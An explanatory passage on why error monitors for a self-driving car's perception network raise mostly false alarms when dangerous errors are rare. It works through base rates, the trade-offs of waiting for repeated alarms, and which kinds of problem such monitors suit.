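Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if dangerous errors are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm for 1% of the other images. In a million images, it will catch 900 errors, miss 100 and raise 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8% of its alarms will be real. At ten images a second, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

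Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the car react only after three alarms in a row. If the images were independent, false alarms would then start about once every 28 hours instead of every ten seconds. But the monitor would catch only 73% of errors that last for three images, and the car would travel another 4 m at 20 m/s before it reacted. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs. For example, a roadworks crew in unfamiliar clothing could set off the alarm for as long as it stayed in view.

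An alarm also helps only if the driver or the car has time to respond safely. Monitors are therefore most useful for problems that develop gradually, such as thickening fog or a dirty lens, and least useful when the network misses a pedestrian at close range.
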